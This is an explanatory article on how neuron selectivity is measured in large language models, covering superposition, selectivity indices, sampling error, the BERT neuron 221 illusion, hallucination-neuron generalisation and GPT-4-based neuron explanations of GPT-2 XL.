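# Measuring how selective neurons are in models too large to inspect exhaustively

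## What selectivity is and what samples of neurons and text can show

A neuron in an artificial neural network is a small calculation that returns one number for each piece of input. It is selective if that number is high for one kind of input and low for nearly everything else. For example, a neuron that is strongly active on French text and barely active on English, German and computer code is selective for French. Selective neurons matter to people who want to understand how a large language model works internally, because they are the easiest parts to describe in words.

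Researchers disagree about whether neurons become more selective as models grow, become less selective, or stay about the same. A model with tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) can have more than a million neurons, so every such claim rests on a sample of neurons, a sample of inputs and a score, often given by another AI model. How far each claim can be trusted depends on what the score measures and on fairly simple sampling arithmetic.

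### Neurons and activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, this list passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention step, which carries information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. The MLP multiplies the token's list h by a matrix of learned weights, adds learned offsets, and puts each result through a simple function φ that keeps large positive values and pushes negative ones to zero or close to it:

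m = φ(W_in h + b_in)

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one coordinate of m. Its value on a given token is its activation. A second matrix, W_out, converts m back into the format that the rest of the model uses. Each neuron's column of W_out, called its output weights, determines what the neuron contributes when it is active.

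Some studies score other components individually in much the same way, such as a channel in a vision model, which is a learned filter that the model applies across an image. The word "unit" covers both these components and neurons. A concept, which many papers call a "feature", is any property of the input that a unit may respond to, such as French text or striped patterns.

A layer's activations form a space with endless possible directions, but single coordinates are worth studying in an MLP layer because the function φ acts on each one separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this makes the coordinates special and makes concepts more likely to line up with them. In a part of the network without such a function, one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and have an identical model with entirely different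 coordinates, so it would be pointless to ask what one coordinate means. The question makes sense in an MLP layer, though a neuron there may still not have a clear meaning.

To compare two neurons, or a neuron with a prediction of its activations, researchers mostly use the Pearson correlation. They take both sets of activations on the same tokens, subtract each set's mean and divide by its standard deviation, then multiply the two results token by token and average the products. The result lies between −1 and 1. Two neurons with activations 0, 0, 0, 4 and 0, 0, 0, 8 on the same four tokens have a correlation of 1, because correlation ignores scale. Activations of 0, 0, 0, 4 and 0, 0, 4, 0 have a correlation of −1/3.

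A highly selective neuron's correlation with anything else depends almost entirely on the few tokens that activate it. If a neuron is active on one token in 10,000, a sample of 10 million tokens contains only about 1,000 that activate it.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a polysemantic neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Elhage and colleagues write that neurons matching a single clean concept seem rare in large language models.

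Their explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by mixing several in each neuron. This is possible because a space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but exponentially many at nearly right angles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, states the strong form of the hypothesis, in which concepts far outnumber dimensions.

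Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network. They trained it to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions and then recover them, varying how often each concept was present. When all five were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important concepts a dimension each and ignored the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

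In the pentagon arrangement, concepts interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, so a concept present at full strength also registers as each of its two neighbours at about a third of full strength. The network can tolerate or filter out this interference as long as neighbouring concepts seldom occur together, which is why rarity matters. If the two dimensions were neurons and one of the five concepts pointed along the first, that neuron would have an activation of 1 for its own concept and 0.31 for two others, so it would be polysemantic even though nothing had gone wrong in training.

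Superposition and polysemanticity are different. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as one possible cause of polysemanticity. Another is the random starting values of a network. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, reports a mathematical result that these values can leave some neurons polysemantic even when there are more neurons than concepts.

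The theory doesn't settle whether neurons should become more selective as a model gets bigger. More neurons mean more room for dedicated ones, but a bigger model may also learn more concepts, so the crowding could stay the same or get worse. A toy model can show what a clean measurement would look like. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks on artificial data built from 512 known concepts. Because they knew the full list, they could switch on each concept alone and divide each neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all 512. A neuron that responds to only one concept scores 1, and one that responds equally to two scores 0.5. They called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999, but noted that the exact threshold was arbitrary.

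Adding neurons to the layer produced more monosemantic ones, but so did changing the learning rate, which sets how large a step training takes at each update. Networks of the same size, with 1,024 neurons each, reached the same error with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 concepts had exactly one dedicated neuron. A comparison between a small and a large model can therefore show the effect of size only if the two were trained in much the same way. Otherwise, some other setting could produce the difference, as the learning rate did in these toy networks.

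### Four ways to score a real neuron

Nobody has the list of concepts for a real model. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, call it impractical to annotate each neuron with a correct answer, partly because different sets of neurons can carry the same concept. Researchers therefore use substitutes, of which four are common: responses to labelled classes, top-activating examples, output weights, and a judge's verdict.

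**Labelled classes.** Sort the inputs into classes, average the neuron's activation within each, and compare the averages. The best-known formula is the class selectivity index of Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, who adapted it from neuroscience and applied it to image classifiers:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

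Here μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the mean activation over the other classes. The index is 0 if the neuron's average is the same for every class and 1 if the neuron is active for only one class.

If a neuron in a language model averages 4 on French text and 1 on each of English, German and code, its selectivity is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. If the same neuron is tested on French and three close relatives, Catalan, Italian and Spanish, and averages 3 on each of the relatives, the index is (4 − 3)/(4 + 3) = 0.14. With all seven classes together, the classes other than French average 2 and the index is 0.33. The index describes a neuron together with a set of classes, so no single value is the true one, and a paper that reports the index needs to report the classes too.

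A high index doesn't mean that a neuron responds to only one class either. If a neuron averages 4 on ten of 1,000 classes and 0 on the rest, its index is 0.98, because the other nine active classes are averaged with 990 inactive ones. Conversely, Morcos and colleagues caution that a unit with a little information about every class scores low, however useful that information may be.

Small changes to the formula matter too. The original assumes that activations are never negative, but many language models use a φ that can output slightly negative values. If a neuron's mean activation is 0.5 on French and −0.1 on everything else, the index equals 1.5, although it is meant to run from 0 to 1. *Feature contamination* (2024) avoids this by taking absolute values in the denominator, but it also compares the top class with the mean of all classes, including the top one. On the first French example,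 that version gives 0.39, while the original gives 0.6.

More selective units are not necessarily more important. Morcos and colleagues switched units off one at a time and measured the damage. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. The researchers also found that batch normalization, a routine technique for stabilising training, lowered selectivity considerably, which is another case where a change in training changed selectivity while network size stayed the same.

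**Top-activating examples.** Researchers run a dataset through the model, keep the inputs that activate the unit most, and look for what they have in common. If the inputs are labelled, researchers can calculate the unit's precision for a class. For example, if 50 of the top 60 images show lamps, its precision for lamps is 0.83. Without labels, someone inspects the inputs. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) uses "class selectivity index" for a number computed from the labels of the top-activating images, which is a different quantity from Morcos and colleagues' index of the same name.

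Measuring selectivity from a neuron's output weights requires no text. This method compares the weights with the direction that represents each word in the vocabulary to determine whether the neuron promotes a few words strongly or all of them faintly. The usual summary is excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. It describes how the neuron affects the model's predictions but doesn't show what activates the neuron.

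A person or another AI model can judge a unit's selectivity by looking at its top-activating examples and deciding whether one concept explains them. Dravid and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the top 20 images for units in vision models, with maps of where in each image the unit was active, and asked for a yes or no. They note that the answer depends on how broadly one defines a concept. A unit that responds to cats and dogs is monosemantic if "mammals" counts as one concept and polysemantic if each species is a separate concept. The answer also depends on how many images the judge sees. When they increased the number from 2 to 50, the share of units judged monosemantic fell, which is expected because each additional image might not fit the concept.

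These methods can disagree widely about the same units. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared them on AlexNet, an early and much-studied image classifier, in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. Of the 2,239 units they analysed in one layer, 1,487 (two thirds) scored above 0.9 on the class selectivity index, but only 14 did on precision among the top 60 images. They also measured the share of a class's images that activated a unit more strongly than any image from any other class, and the highest share for any unit in the network was 8%.

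One of their units shows how this happens. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 were Monarch butterflies, and its class selectivity index was 0.92. The top images alone would suggest a butterfly detector, but they included only 5% of the dataset's 1,241 Monarch butterflies, and the unit's activation was exactly zero for 72 others. Gale and colleagues then looked for the threshold that best separated butterflies from other images, weighing the share of butterflies above it against the share of other images above it. More than 99% of the images above that threshold showed something else. Only about one image in 580 was a butterfly, so a threshold that admits a tenth of the other images lets in about 72,000 of them.

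Gale and colleagues may be too strict. They grant that the word "detector" is partly a matter of terminology, and that the unit does respond to something more common in Monarch butterflies than elsewhere. So in practice, percentages of "selective neurons" from studies that use different scores are not directly comparable.

### Why nobody inspects everything

Dravid and colleagues studied language models with roughly 40,000 to 2 million neurons and ran them on about 10 million tokens, as much text as perhaps a hundred novels. Take a model towards the upper end, with 1.5 million neurons. Each neuron has one activation per token, which makes

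1,500,000 × 10,000,000 = 1.5 × 10^13 activations.

At two bytes each, that is 30 terabytes for one model and a modest amount of text. A researcher can avoid storing everything by keeping only running statistics, such as each neuron's mean and its 20 highest activations, but must decide beforehand what to keep and run the model again for any new question.

Interpreting the result is a bigger problem than storage. A person who spent one minute on each neuron would need 25,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work. This is the main reason for handing the job to other AI models.

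Even then, the inspection would cover only the text that went in. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber those in any collection of text. A complete table of activations on 10 million tokens fully describes the neurons on those tokens, but it is only a sample of how they respond to text in general. A different corpus can suggest a different meaning for the same neuron, as happened with a neuron in the language model BERT.

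### Sampling neurons

Suppose a judge examines 100 neurons drawn at random from a model and finds 70 monosemantic. The standard error of that percentage is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points, and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 9 points. The model's true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 79%.

The margin of error barely depends on the number of neurons in the model. A random sample of 100 is about as good for 1.5 million neurons as for 40,000, so examining only a small fraction is not a problem in itself. Comparisons between models need larger samples. If a second, larger model scores 60 out of 100, ten points below the first, the drop could well be luck, because both figures have sampling error and the margin on the difference is about 13 points. With 500 neurons per model, the margin on each percentage falls to 4 points, and getting it down to 1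 point takes about 8,000 neurons.

All of this assumes that the verdicts are correct and the sample is random. Neurons from a single layer support conclusions only about that layer. If the judge calls neurons selective too readily, the percentage will be too high, and sampling more neurons won't correct it.

Random sampling measures common kinds of neurons more easily than rare ones. Suppose 1 in 10,000 neurons is of an interesting kind, which would mean 150 of them in a model with 1.5 million neurons. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of containing none of them. To have a 95% chance of containing at least one, the sample must have about 30,000 neurons. A researcher who examines 1,000 random neurons and finds none of some kind can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are of that kind, which in this model could still be as many as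 about 4,500 neurons.

So a random sample of neurons can show what most neurons in a model are like, but it is nearly useless for finding out whether the model has any neuron that does a particular thing. Researchers who want to know that have to search for such a neuron, and searching introduces its own bias.

### Sampling text

The same calculation applies to inputs. If a concept appears on average once in 10 million tokens, a random sample of 10 million tokens misses it about 37% of the time (1/e). The chance of missing it is higher in real text because mentions cluster within documents. An article about an obscure parasite, for example, mentions the parasite repeatedly. If the average frequency is the same but each document that mentions the concept does so ten times, a 10-million-token sample of whole documents misses the concept about 90% of the time.

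If a neuron is devoted to a concept that the text sample lacks, it still has 20 top-activating examples. These are the other inputs that activated it most, and a judge will probably find them unrelated and call the neuron polysemantic. If the concept appears once, the list has one correct example and 19 others. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes rare concepts as the natural candidates for superposition, so the concepts that a text sample is most likely to miss are also the ones whose representation is most disputed.

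Lists of top examples also give little information about a neuron's ordinary activity, though they may fairly represent what it responds to at full strength. In a sample of 10 million tokens, a neuron that is noticeably active on 1% of tokens is active on 100,000 of them, and a top-20 list shows only 20.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much this leaves out in ResNet-50, another image classifier. They set one unit at a time to zero, recorded how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 images, and calculated what share of the total change came from the images that activated the unit most. The top 15 images accounted for about 0.26%, the top 2% (1,000 images) for about 10%, and the top half for 77%. Highly activating images matter more than average ones, especially in the later layers, but there are so few of them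 that their combined share is small.

A unit can also respond to unrelated things at high and low activations. One unit in ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A judge shown only the top 20 images would see snow and reasonably call the unit monosemantic. Language models could differ, since a neuron that is inactive on most tokens has less activity outside its top examples to miss, but the top examples alone can't show whether they do.

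The top 20 examples are also a different fraction of the data in different studies. They are 1 in 2,500 of a set of 50,000 images, but 1 in 500,000 of a set of 10 million tokens. The second sample is much more extreme, and units tend to look cleaner at the extreme, so results from the "top 20 examples" in two studies may describe quite different parts of a unit's behaviour.

### Searching for the best neuron

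Many studies start with a concept, score every neuron in the model on how well it fits that concept, and report the highest-scoring one. That neuron's score is biased upwards, and the bias grows with the number of neurons.

Suppose no neuron in a model has anything to do with French. Some neurons will still score above chance on a finite test by luck. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of 40,000 such neurons will score about 4 standard errors above chance, and the best of 2 million about 5. The best score would therefore rise with model size through luck alone.

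How much this matters depends on the test. Suppose each neuron has to tell French from other text, half the examples are French, and guessing gets 50%:

| Test examples | Standard error | Best of 40,000 irrelevant neurons | Best of 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 70% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 56% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 52% | 52.5% |

With 100 examples, a neuron that has nothing to do with French reaches 75% by luck. With 10,000, the effect is small enough to ignore for most purposes. Another simple remedy is to choose the neuron on one set of examples and score it on another. A lucky neuron then falls back to about 50%, while a real French neuron keeps most of its score. The real one usually still loses a little, because it probably had some luck in ranking first out of 2 million.

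Testing on fresh examples cannot show that training made a neuron selective, because a network can be selective without having learned anything. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019) simulated 14 networks of brain cells wired at random and tested each cell for a preference between two categories, using shuffled labels for comparison. Between 14% and 82% of cells, depending on the network, had a statistically significant preference. These preferences were weak but real, and would have held up on new data. To show that training is responsible, a researcher needs to run the same search on an untrained model.

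Combining neurons raises the baseline again. Fan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise parts of speech from small sets of units in BERT. With 30 units that various methods had picked as the most relevant, average accuracy was between 0.91 and 0.95. With 30 units picked at random it was 0.81. With 100 random units it was 0.92, so accuracy that high does not by itself show that the chosen units are especially relevant.

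The figures of 4 and 5 standard errors assume that neurons are independent and that errors are roughly normal even in the far tail. Real models satisfy neither assumption exactly. Neurons in a trained network often resemble one another, and 2 million largely redundant neurons behave like a smaller number of independent ones, so the highest chance score would be lower than the table suggests. But if a score is an average of activations and a few tokens produce enormous ones, extreme scores are more common than under a normal distribution, and the highest chance score could exceed 5 standard errors.

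A further assumption behind the simple standard error formula is that tokens are independent. Tokens from the same document are not, since a page of French contains hundreds of French tokens in a row, all on one subject and usually by one author. Survey statisticians correct for such clustering by dividing the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of tokens per document and ρ is the correlation between two tokens from the same document. With 1,000 tokens per document and a correlation of only 0.01, the divisor is about 11, so 10 million tokens give only as much precision as about 900,000 independent ones, and the true standard errors are more than three times as large as the formula gives. Held-out test examples must also come from different documents than those used to choose the neuron, because the second half of a document is hardly an independent test of a neuron chosen on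 the first half.

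## One BERT neuron that seemed to mean different things in different texts

Testing a neuron on fresh documents guards against a description that fit the original documents by chance, but the fresh documents usually come from the same corpus. A description based on encyclopedia articles can pass every test on further encyclopedia articles and still fail on novels. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a neuron that seemed to have one clear meaning in one corpus and a different clear meaning in another.

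This result comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT reads a whole passage at once and returns a list of numbers for each token, whereas the models behind today's chatbots continue a text. Other programs can use these numbers, for instance to sort sentences by topic. BERT also puts a marker in front of the passage, and researchers often treat the final layer's list for that marker as a summary of the sentence, called its embedding. The embedding makes each sentence a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

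Neuron 221, the best-known example, is one coordinate of that embedding rather than an MLP neuron, which affects how far the result extends. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran sentences from several corpora through BERT and looked for what the sentences with the highest values on that coordinate had in common within each corpus. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that the coordinate supported three confident but incompatible descriptions in three corpora.

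A careful researcher with only one of those corpora would have had little reason to doubt their description of the neuron, because all the evidence against it was in the other corpora. The top sentences did share something, and more sentences from the same corpus would probably have fit the description too.

### How common the effect was

Neuron 221 might have been an exception, so Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators read the top sentences for 25 coordinates and write down any pattern they saw. They found one in 80% of the sets, and an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate across four corpora. If each coordinate had one set per corpus, an 80% rate means about 3.2 sets with a pattern. A coordinate would then average 3.2 distinct patterns if the patterns always differed between corpora, and about 1 if they were always the same. The observed 2.5 is closer to what we would expect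 if they always differed.

The annotators also looked at the top sentences for 33 random directions. A random direction is a weighted sum of all the coordinates, with weights picked at random. There is no reason to expect it to stand for anything, yet the annotators found patterns in the top sentences for 82% of these directions. They found patterns in four (14%) of 29 sets of randomly picked sentences.

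The paper gives no confidence intervals, as the review points out. If each coordinate and each direction counts as one observation, a rough margin of error on the difference between 80% and 82% is about 20 points, so coordinates could be moderately easier or harder to describe than random directions. The gap between either of them and the random sentences is more than 60 points, which is far too large to be due to chance.

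This comparison may not apply to MLP neurons, which might do better than random directions. BERT's embedding has no function φ acting on each coordinate separately, so by Elhage and colleagues' argument there was little reason to expect its coordinates to be special. An MLP neuron's apparent meaning can still depend on the corpus, though. If a polysemantic neuron responds to French text and to chemical formulas, a corpus without chemistry will make it look like a French neuron.

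### Why a direction without meaning looks meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and to the narrowness of text corpora. A sentence with embedding x has the activation

a(x) = v · x = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + …

in the direction v. Coordinate 221 is the special case where v has a 1 in position 221 and zeros everywhere else.

Sentences with similar meanings tend to have nearby embeddings. If v has length 1, the activations of two sentences can't differ by more than the distance between their embeddings, so similar sentences get similar activations in every direction, including meaningless ones. Sentences on one subject form a cluster, and the cluster that extends furthest along v supplies most of the top-activating examples. These examples share a subject because they come from the same cluster, whether or not v represents that subject.

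Different corpora also occupy different regions of the space, because each contains only a small fraction of possible English sentences. The cluster that extends furthest in one corpus may not exist in another, where a cluster about a different subject extends furthest.

Suppose sentences about sport average 2.0 on some coordinate and sentences from recipes average 1.6, both with a standard deviation of 0.2, and everything else is far lower. A researcher who looks at the top 20 sentences in a corpus of sports news will find that they are all about sport, while one who uses a corpus of household advice will find that they all come from recipes. Each would describe the examples correctly but would be wrong to conclude that the coordinate stands for that one topic.

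Part of the 80% also comes from the annotators, since people are good at finding patterns. Judging by the 14% for random sentences, that part is small.

Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguish concepts by how widely they hold. A local concept holds only in a small region of the space, such as one clump. A dataset-level concept direction tracks a property throughout one corpus but not necessarily outside it, and a global one tracks the same property in text of any kind. Researchers can't distinguish these from top-activating examples alone, because all three produce a coherent list. They also have to look at sentences with middling and low activations to distinguish a local concept from a dataset-level one. They need a second corpus to distinguish a dataset-level concept from a global one, and agreement between two corpora is only evidence that the concept holds in others.

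A dataset-level direction can still be useful if the model will only ever read one kind of text, such as insurance claims, and the direction works on that text. It becomes a problem when someone uses it to describe how selective the model's neurons are in general.

### Whether a mixed corpus solves the problem

An obvious response is to use a more varied corpus. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, using text from The Pile, a large collection that includes code, books and academic writing. They studied only "next-token neurons", which are MLP neurons that promote one particular word. They suggest that both choices may protect their results from the illusion.

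To find next-token neurons, they scored each neuron by the best match between its output weights and any token's embedding:

s = max over tokens t of (w_out · e_t)

In GPT-2 Large they kept the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers. Any protection this restriction gives therefore applies to 200 of roughly 184,000 neurons, or about one in 900.

A next-token neuron's output weights are fixed after training, so a neuron whose weights match "number" pushes the model towards predicting "number" whenever it is active, in any corpus. But what activates it can vary with the text. Neo and colleagues found a "number" neuron that one attention head activates in phrases like "debuted at number one" and another activates in phrases like "account number". This neuron would seem to respond to rankings in a corpus of pop charts and to identification numbers in a corpus of bank forms.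 They assumed, but did not test, that next-token neurons behave more consistently across corpora than other neurons.

Their evidence for the mixed corpus is more direct. They ran 10,000 prompts from The Pile and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. They tabulate 50 pairs, each made up of a neuron and an attention head. The top prompts for every pair came from at least two of The Pile's component datasets, and for 37 pairs they came from three to five. A pattern that holds across several datasets is less likely to be peculiar to one of them. However, they did not describe each neuron separately from its top prompts in each dataset and then compare the descriptions, which is the test that revealed neuron 221's different apparent meanings. They also acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum only in one kind of text.

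The deeper problem is that a mixed corpus still has a particular mix. Here is the sport and recipe coordinate again, with different proportions of each:

| Sentences in the corpus | Top 20 | Likely description |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 on sport | 20 on sport | sport |
| 1,000 recipes | 20 recipes | recipes |
| 1,000 on sport, 1,000 recipes | 20 on sport | sport |
| 1,000 on sport, 1 million recipes | about 11 on sport, 9 recipes | polysemantic |

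The coordinate is the same in every row. In the third row, mixing the corpora makes things worse, because the recipes are in the corpus but never reach the top 20. The researcher confidently settles on one description and no longer sees the disagreement that would have revealed the problem. Mixing helps only if the researcher also records each sentence's source and looks at the top examples from each, or looks further down the list.

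La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, took the second route with vision models. Earlier methods of this kind explained only about the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues divided the whole range into intervals, looked for an explanation of each, and found that the explanation changes with the interval. On the mixed corpus in the third row, an explanation of the activations between 1.4 and 1.8 would have identified the recipes.

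Using The Pile is easier to justify when the model was trained on it, because its mix of text is then the mix that shaped the neurons. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a six-layer model trained on The Pile, starting from each neuron's top 20 examples in the training data. Aware of the illusion, they made more examples by swapping important words for likely substitutes and keeping the variants that still activated the neuron at least half as strongly. These variants show more of how the neuron responds to text similar to each example, but swapping a word in a sentence about sport is unlikely to turn it into text on a different subject, such as cooking. They then tested their descriptions on half of the same top 20 examples, so missing a second meaning that appeared only outside the top 20 would not have lowered the score.

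Researchers still pool text from different sources. *NeuronScope* (2026), which explains neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, combines highly activating examples from one collection of chatbot conversations and one of web pages. It looks for several concepts per neuron, which should help with mixtures like the one in the last row of the table, but it can only find concepts that appear in the pooled examples.

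Two broad corpora can also give different results. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored explanations of units from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few learned directions. The ranking of the units changed even between The Pile and C4, another general collection of web text.

Statistical guarantees don't remove the dependence on the dataset either. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a bootstrap, which draws many new datasets at random from the one available, explains the neuron on each, and reports a set of concepts that probably contains the right one. This is a good test of whether an explanation depends on which sentences happened to be in the sample. But if the original dataset contains only sports news, so will every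 resampled one, and the bootstrap can't test whether the explanation holds for other kinds of text.

### How much the mix matters in a newer model

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, measured the effect of the mix on all 147,456 MLP neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for computer code. Starting from concepts rather than neurons, he took 188 elements of the Python programming language, such as the `for` loop. For each element, he generated prompts that contain it and prompts that contain the same word in another role, such as inside a comment. A neuron's score for an element is the difference between its average activations on the two sets of prompts, in units of the neuron's ordinary variation. The scores of all the neurons make up the element's profile.

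He then generated a second set of prompts in the same proportions, with different names and surrounding code, to see how much a profile changes by chance. The typical cosine between the two versions was 0.986, where 1 means that the profiles point in exactly the same direction. As a distance, this is

d = √(2(1 − 0.986)) ≈ 0.17.

Changing the proportions of the surrounding material, such as how often other statements appear near a loop, moved the typical profile by 2.34 times the chance distance. The profile stayed within the chance distance for only 4 of the 188 elements. So the mix affects the profile even within a single programming language.

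The effect isn't large, though. A distance of 2.34 × 0.17 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.92, so the new profile is still much like the old one. The multiple of 2.34 may itself be a little high, because both sets of prompts use the same basic forms of each element, which makes the chance distance too small. This change is much smaller than the one Bolukbasi and colleagues found, where one coordinate got three incompatible descriptions. They let each corpus suggest the concept, while Wilam fixed the concept in advance and changed only its surroundings. Asking how strongly a neuron responds to `for` loops seems much safer than asking what it means.

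### Neurons that work on one dataset and fail on the next

The argument has since moved to neurons that predict when a chatbot will hallucinate (give a fluent but false answer). *H-Neurons* (2025) trained a simple classifier on the activations of a small set of neurons, using general-knowledge questions, and reports that the classifier also worked on biomedical questions and questions about things that don't exist. It concludes that the neurons capture general patterns of hallucination rather than quirks of one dataset.

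Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested more distant datasets. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of six areas: general knowledge, law, finance, school science, moral judgement and security flaws in code. They trained a classifier on each area and tested it on all six. They measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average AUROC was 0.783 when the classifiers were tested on the area they were trained on, but fell to 0.563, not far above guessing, when they were tested on the other areas.

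These results conflict less than they seem to. All the test sets in *H-Neurons* consist of factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi's finance questions ask whether a phrase is positive or negative, and their code questions ask whether a program is vulnerable. A model that misjudges the tone of a phrase has made a mistake without inventing a fact, and there's no obvious reason why the same neurons should be involved. Vaddi and Vaddi's results do show that nobody should take a detector from one area and trust it in another.

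These results don't show that each area has its own hallucination neurons. The classifiers use a penalty that keeps the number of neurons small, and *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that such a penalty makes the choice among neurons with correlated activations more or less arbitrary. Vaddi and Vaddi retrained their classifiers with different random seeds and found that, on average, only 47% of the neurons selected by either of two runs were selected by both. Because the selection varies this much on the same data, finding different neurons in different areas is weak evidence that the mechanisms differ.

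Bolukbasi and colleagues found the illusion in combinations of coordinates as well as single ones, and the evidence from recent models is mixed here too. Several groups have looked for a direction that separates true statements or correct answers from false ones. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) computed one from each of three question sets in five models. No two directions from different sets had a cosine above 0.31, and most of the cosines were within 0.17 of zero. By that measure, the directions are mostly dataset-level. But random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016, so even a cosine of 0.17 would suggest some overlap. The direction from one set of science questions also improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 4.8 to 12.9 percentage points in the three models for which the paper highlights this result. *Testing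 the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that such directions also change with the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested the mixed-corpus remedy on these directions by training classifiers on several tasks together. When the mix included every test task, these classifiers did only slightly worse than classifiers trained on a single task. When the test task was left out, a direction built from the other tasks did worse than one trained on the test task, and mixing helped much less.

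## OpenAI's automatic explanations of every neuron in GPT-2 XL

Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators read the top sentences for 25 coordinates. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 MLP neurons (6,400 in each of its 48 layers), far too many for people to explain by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to write the explanations, and published an explanation and a score for every neuron.

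OpenAI also tried the method on models of different sizes, and the scores were lower for larger models. Larger models may have less selective neurons, but the score also depends on the explanation, the AI model that applies it and the choice of text, and any of these could have caused the drop.

### Explaining, simulating and scoring

The model under study, called the subject model, is GPT-2 XL. An explainer model writes an explanation of a neuron, and a simulator model uses the explanation to predict the neuron's activations. GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator.

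**Explaining.** The prompt gives GPT-4 five 64-token excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, taken from text like GPT-2's training data. Each token appears with the neuron's activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), if the neuron is active on fewer than 20% of tokens, the prompt also picks out the tokens with non-zero activations so that GPT-4 doesn't have to read long runs of zeros. GPT-4 then writes a short explanation, such as "military-related words".

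To simulate a neuron, GPT-4 starts afresh with only the neuron's explanation and some text. For each token, it assigns a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10. The predicted activation is the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If GPT-4 gives 8 a probability of 50%, 10 a probability of 30% and 0 a probability of 20%, the prediction is 7.

**Scoring.** The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones. Here is an invented example with six tokens, for the explanation "military-related words":

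| | The | soldiers | marched | past | the | bakery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows have a mean of 2. After subtracting it, the products of the two rows add up to 64, the squares of the real row to 80 and the squares of the simulated row to 56. The score is

64 / √(80 × 56) = 0.96.

Suppose the neuron also responds to shops, so its real activation on "bakery" is 6. The simulator still predicts 0 because the explanation doesn't mention shops, and the score drops to 0.75. The score would have stayed high if the explanation had been "military words and shops" and the simulator had applied it well. A polysemantic neuron can therefore score well if its explanation lists everything it responds to. A wrong explanation can also give a perfectly selective neuron a bad score.

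The square of the score is the share of the variation in the neuron's activations that the simulation accounts for, after the best possible rescaling of the simulated values. A score of 0.8 means 64% of the variation, and a score of 0.15 means about 2%.

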